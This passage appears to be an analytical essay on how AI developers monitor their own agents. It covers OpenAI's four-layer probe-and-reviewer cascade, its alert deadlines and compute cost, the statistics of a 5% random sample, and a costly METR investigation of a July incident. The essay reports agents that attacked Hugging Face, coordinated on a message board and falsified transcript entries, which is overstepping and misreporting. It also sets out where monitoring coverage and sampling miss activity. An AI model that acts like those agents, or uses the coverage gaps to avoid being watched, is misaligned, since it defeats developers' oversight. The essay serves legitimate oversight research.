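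OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents under the rule costs roughly 20% of the inference compute the agents use, with large differences between workloads. According to a spokesperson cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the cost reflects internal research. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of monitoring customers' use.

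At the same prices and with caching, the 60-message run used earlier to price monitors costs about 53 cents. A monitor that reads the run once at the end costs 12 cents, or 23% of that, and one that follows the run and scores each of the agent's messages costs 30 cents, or 57%. So if prices are a fair proxy for compute, a 20% overhead is close to the cost of having an equally expensive model read everything once.

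OpenAI instead spends the money on a cascade that starts with activation probes. Probes need very little compute, so most of the 20% presumably goes to the later stages. In this example, escalating 2% of runs for a single full reading would add only about half a percent to the cost, so OpenAI must be escalating far more runs or spending far more on each escalated run. Either would be reasonable after July, but outsiders can't tell which OpenAI chose because the August statement doesn't break the figure down.

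Besides using compute, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended the monitoring. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other workloads had yet to move to safer environments. Much of this delay came from security work that a monitor would not have replaced. But if an early alert had prevented the breach, the company might have made the same changes without stopping so much work at once.

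### Four layers and two deadlines

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, divides the system into four numbered layers, followed by a human response:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes. They are the only part of the cascade that sees every token the model produces.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, a language model that judges activity the probes have escalated.
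- Layer 2 is an investigative agent. An agent can take several steps and look for further evidence, so a case costs more here than a single reading would, and the cost is harder to predict.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation, the last stage before the human response.

According to the August statement, the stages after the probes use more and more compute. They check the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

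This order has an advantage that the July investigation lacked, because a probe supplies evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Henry points out that the investigators had little to go on except what the agents had written, and that METR's 91 pages never mention activations. Evidence from probes is still limited. Henry, who builds them, says that they detect the presence of a concept, not an intention, and has not yet shown that they work on agents that know about them.

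OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even if everyone meets these targets, a serious case could continue for up to an hour after detection.

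When the first deadline starts matters as much as its length. In March, the 30 minutes began when an interaction ended, which could be three days after the harmful step if an agent worked for three days. In August, they began when the system surfaced the activity. A probe can surface activity almost immediately because it runs while the model is still writing. Harm that is recognisable only across many messages will take longer to surface, and neither deadline includes that time.

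The pausing rule also puts the burden of proof on those who want the run to continue. This makes a missed deadline safer, but every false alarm that staff cannot clear within half an hour interrupts research. If such interruptions became common, the company would have a strong reason to raise the alert threshold.

### What a 5% sample can reveal

OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for review. This sample can reveal a gap in the probes only if it includes an incident they missed. If the probes have missed *m* incidents and each has a 5% chance of selection, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.95^*m*.

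| Missed incidents | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

With 20 missed incidents, more than a third of such samples would contain none of them. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the incidents in its sample, the chance of discovering at least one of the 20 falls from 64% to 56%.

A sample with no incidents is weak reassurance, because it lets the developer say with 95% confidence only that the probes missed fewer than 59 incidents. If the sample contains one incident, the best estimate is 20, but any number from 1 to about 110 would be consistent with the result.

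The sample is much more useful for large incidents. If the July evaluation had run under the new system and the probes had missed every agent, a 5% sample of finished runs would have contained about 35 of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would also have had a 92% chance of including at least one of the first 50 agents on the message board, although the reviewer might not have read that run in time. But the sample would miss an isolated act by one agent 95% of the time.

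A developer can gain more certainty by reading a larger sample of runs. At the prices in the example above, reading 5% of runs in full once costs about 1% as much as the inference being monitored. A 20% sample would cost under 5% and would have a 99% chance of including at least one of 20 missed incidents. However, a sample of any size would miss activity outside the system's coverage, because the developer samples only from what the system monitors.

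### The cost of looking back

When monitoring misses an incident, or isn't running, someone has to reconstruct the events afterwards. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

The amount of text explains much of the cost. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. If the transcripts average two million tokens, having a model read all of them once at $4 per million tokens costs about $10,400, so $400,000 would pay for 38 such readings. A monitor checks only whether a run looks dangerous, but investigators have to find out who started the message board, why others joined and what they concealed, and many of these questions require another pass through the record.

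Token limits also constrained speed. Hall and Thompson report that their limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. On the same assumption about length, that would cut the time for one pass through the transcripts from 65 minutes to under 7. The team had planned to stay two days, so waiting an hour for every new question would have used up much of the visit.

The investigation also shows what investigators can miss by stopping early. METR first planned a single visit. After METR questioned in its first report how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited the team back, and it did so again after METR noted in its second report that the data were incomplete. METR says that both return visits substantially deepened its understanding and led to significant revisions. For instance, the investigators first took the word PHASEONE in the messages for a stage of a joint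 project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had given hundreds of assignments to the others, so a report written after two days would have missed one of the main organisers.

More money would not have removed every limit. The main model in the incident was an internal research model that METR could not query, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications METR found were small, but it could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. METR also acknowledged that it had no protection against deception by its AI analysts.

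The investigation left out several large questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the compromise went. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that an investigation that also traced the causes could take weeks or months. METR estimates that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. Few outside groups could afford that on their own, so how thoroughly anyone investigates an incident may depend on what the developer is willing to provide.

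### The figures outsiders would need

A report from the 2026 winter fellowship at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, examined whether outsiders can judge this kind of after-the-fact monitoring from what companies publish. It concluded that they cannot. Its proposals concern synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that a company constructs to resemble the harmful things a misaligned agent might do. The report asks companies to do five things:

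1. Publish the share of model outputs that they monitor, separately for each type of deployment.
2. Publish the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review.
3. Publish the share of those attacks that the human reviewers then escalate.
4. Publish the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real model might attempt, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

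A single detection rate is not enough to show how many attacks a company catches. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 synthetic attacks, a later filter discards 30 of these as harmless, and human reviewers escalate 54 of the remaining 60. A company that published only the first step would report 90%, but the whole process catches 54%. If the system covers 60% of the company's activity and real attacks are spread evenly across all of it, the process would catch about 32% of them.

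The fellowship report found a gap of this kind at Anthropic, which publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a person. It also criticized OpenAI's evidence, on the grounds that agreement with employees' own reports is weak evidence if employees catch only the obvious cases. OpenAI's October account goes further than its March account, with sections on tests against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming.

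The first recommendation looks the most valuable given what happened in July. If OpenAI had published separate coverage figures for coding, training and evaluations in March, readers could have seen that some were much lower than the 99.9% figure, and the company might have treated the gap as more urgent.

Compute spending isn't on the list, and it would be a poor substitute for the other figures, because a developer can spend 20% of its inference compute on a monitor that misses most attacks. It is still useful alongside a detection rate, because other laboratories can then see how much compute a given level of detection takes.

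One argument against publication is that models may learn from public text how much of their activity goes unread. One reply is that a capable model would expect monitoring anyway. A member of OpenAI's monitoring team has also said that making such monitoring normal across the industry is more important. Companies can limit the risk by giving the sensitive details to outside testers instead of the public. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a three-week test in which they had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. Their 61-page report, which dealt largely with the share of agent activity that OpenAI monitors, went to the company's researchers and security staff. Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the testers' judgment but no longer has to rely on the developer's alone.

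OpenAI has also begun to publish individual cases. In September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, and readers cannot calculate a rate from six reports without knowing how many runs the company monitored and how many cases it left out. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* presented monitoring in training and internal use as one of three kinds of evidence, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

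### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other protocols

Anthropic describes its internal monitoring in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A METR staff member with substantial access spent three weeks testing part of that system and found several new weaknesses (METR, 2026). Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and none severely undermined the report's main claims. These findings are useful outside evidence, but they do not show what share of Anthropic's agent activity is monitored, how quickly an alert reaches a person, or how much compute the monitoring uses. Anthropic does not appear to have published an overhead figure to compare with OpenAI's 20%.

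Even less information is available about Google DeepMind. The GovAI fellowship report identified only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published anything about after-the-fact monitoring of their internal agents. Google's work on probes for Gemini gives error rates and relative costs, but it concerns misuse by customers, as does Anthropic's work on classifiers against weapons-related requests. Both companies have disclosed more about monitoring their users than about monitoring their own agents.

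No laboratory appears to have announced that it relies on debate or recursive reward modeling to oversee a model in use. Google DeepMind has trained a Gemini-class model with a critic, but as a research experiment. DeepSeek came closer to recursion when it trained one model to check the faults that another model reported in mathematical proofs. OpenAI's four layers resemble neither protocol, since no model argues the other side and no helper trains its successor. There are therefore no published figures on coverage, delay or cost in practice for the protocols with the strongest theorems.
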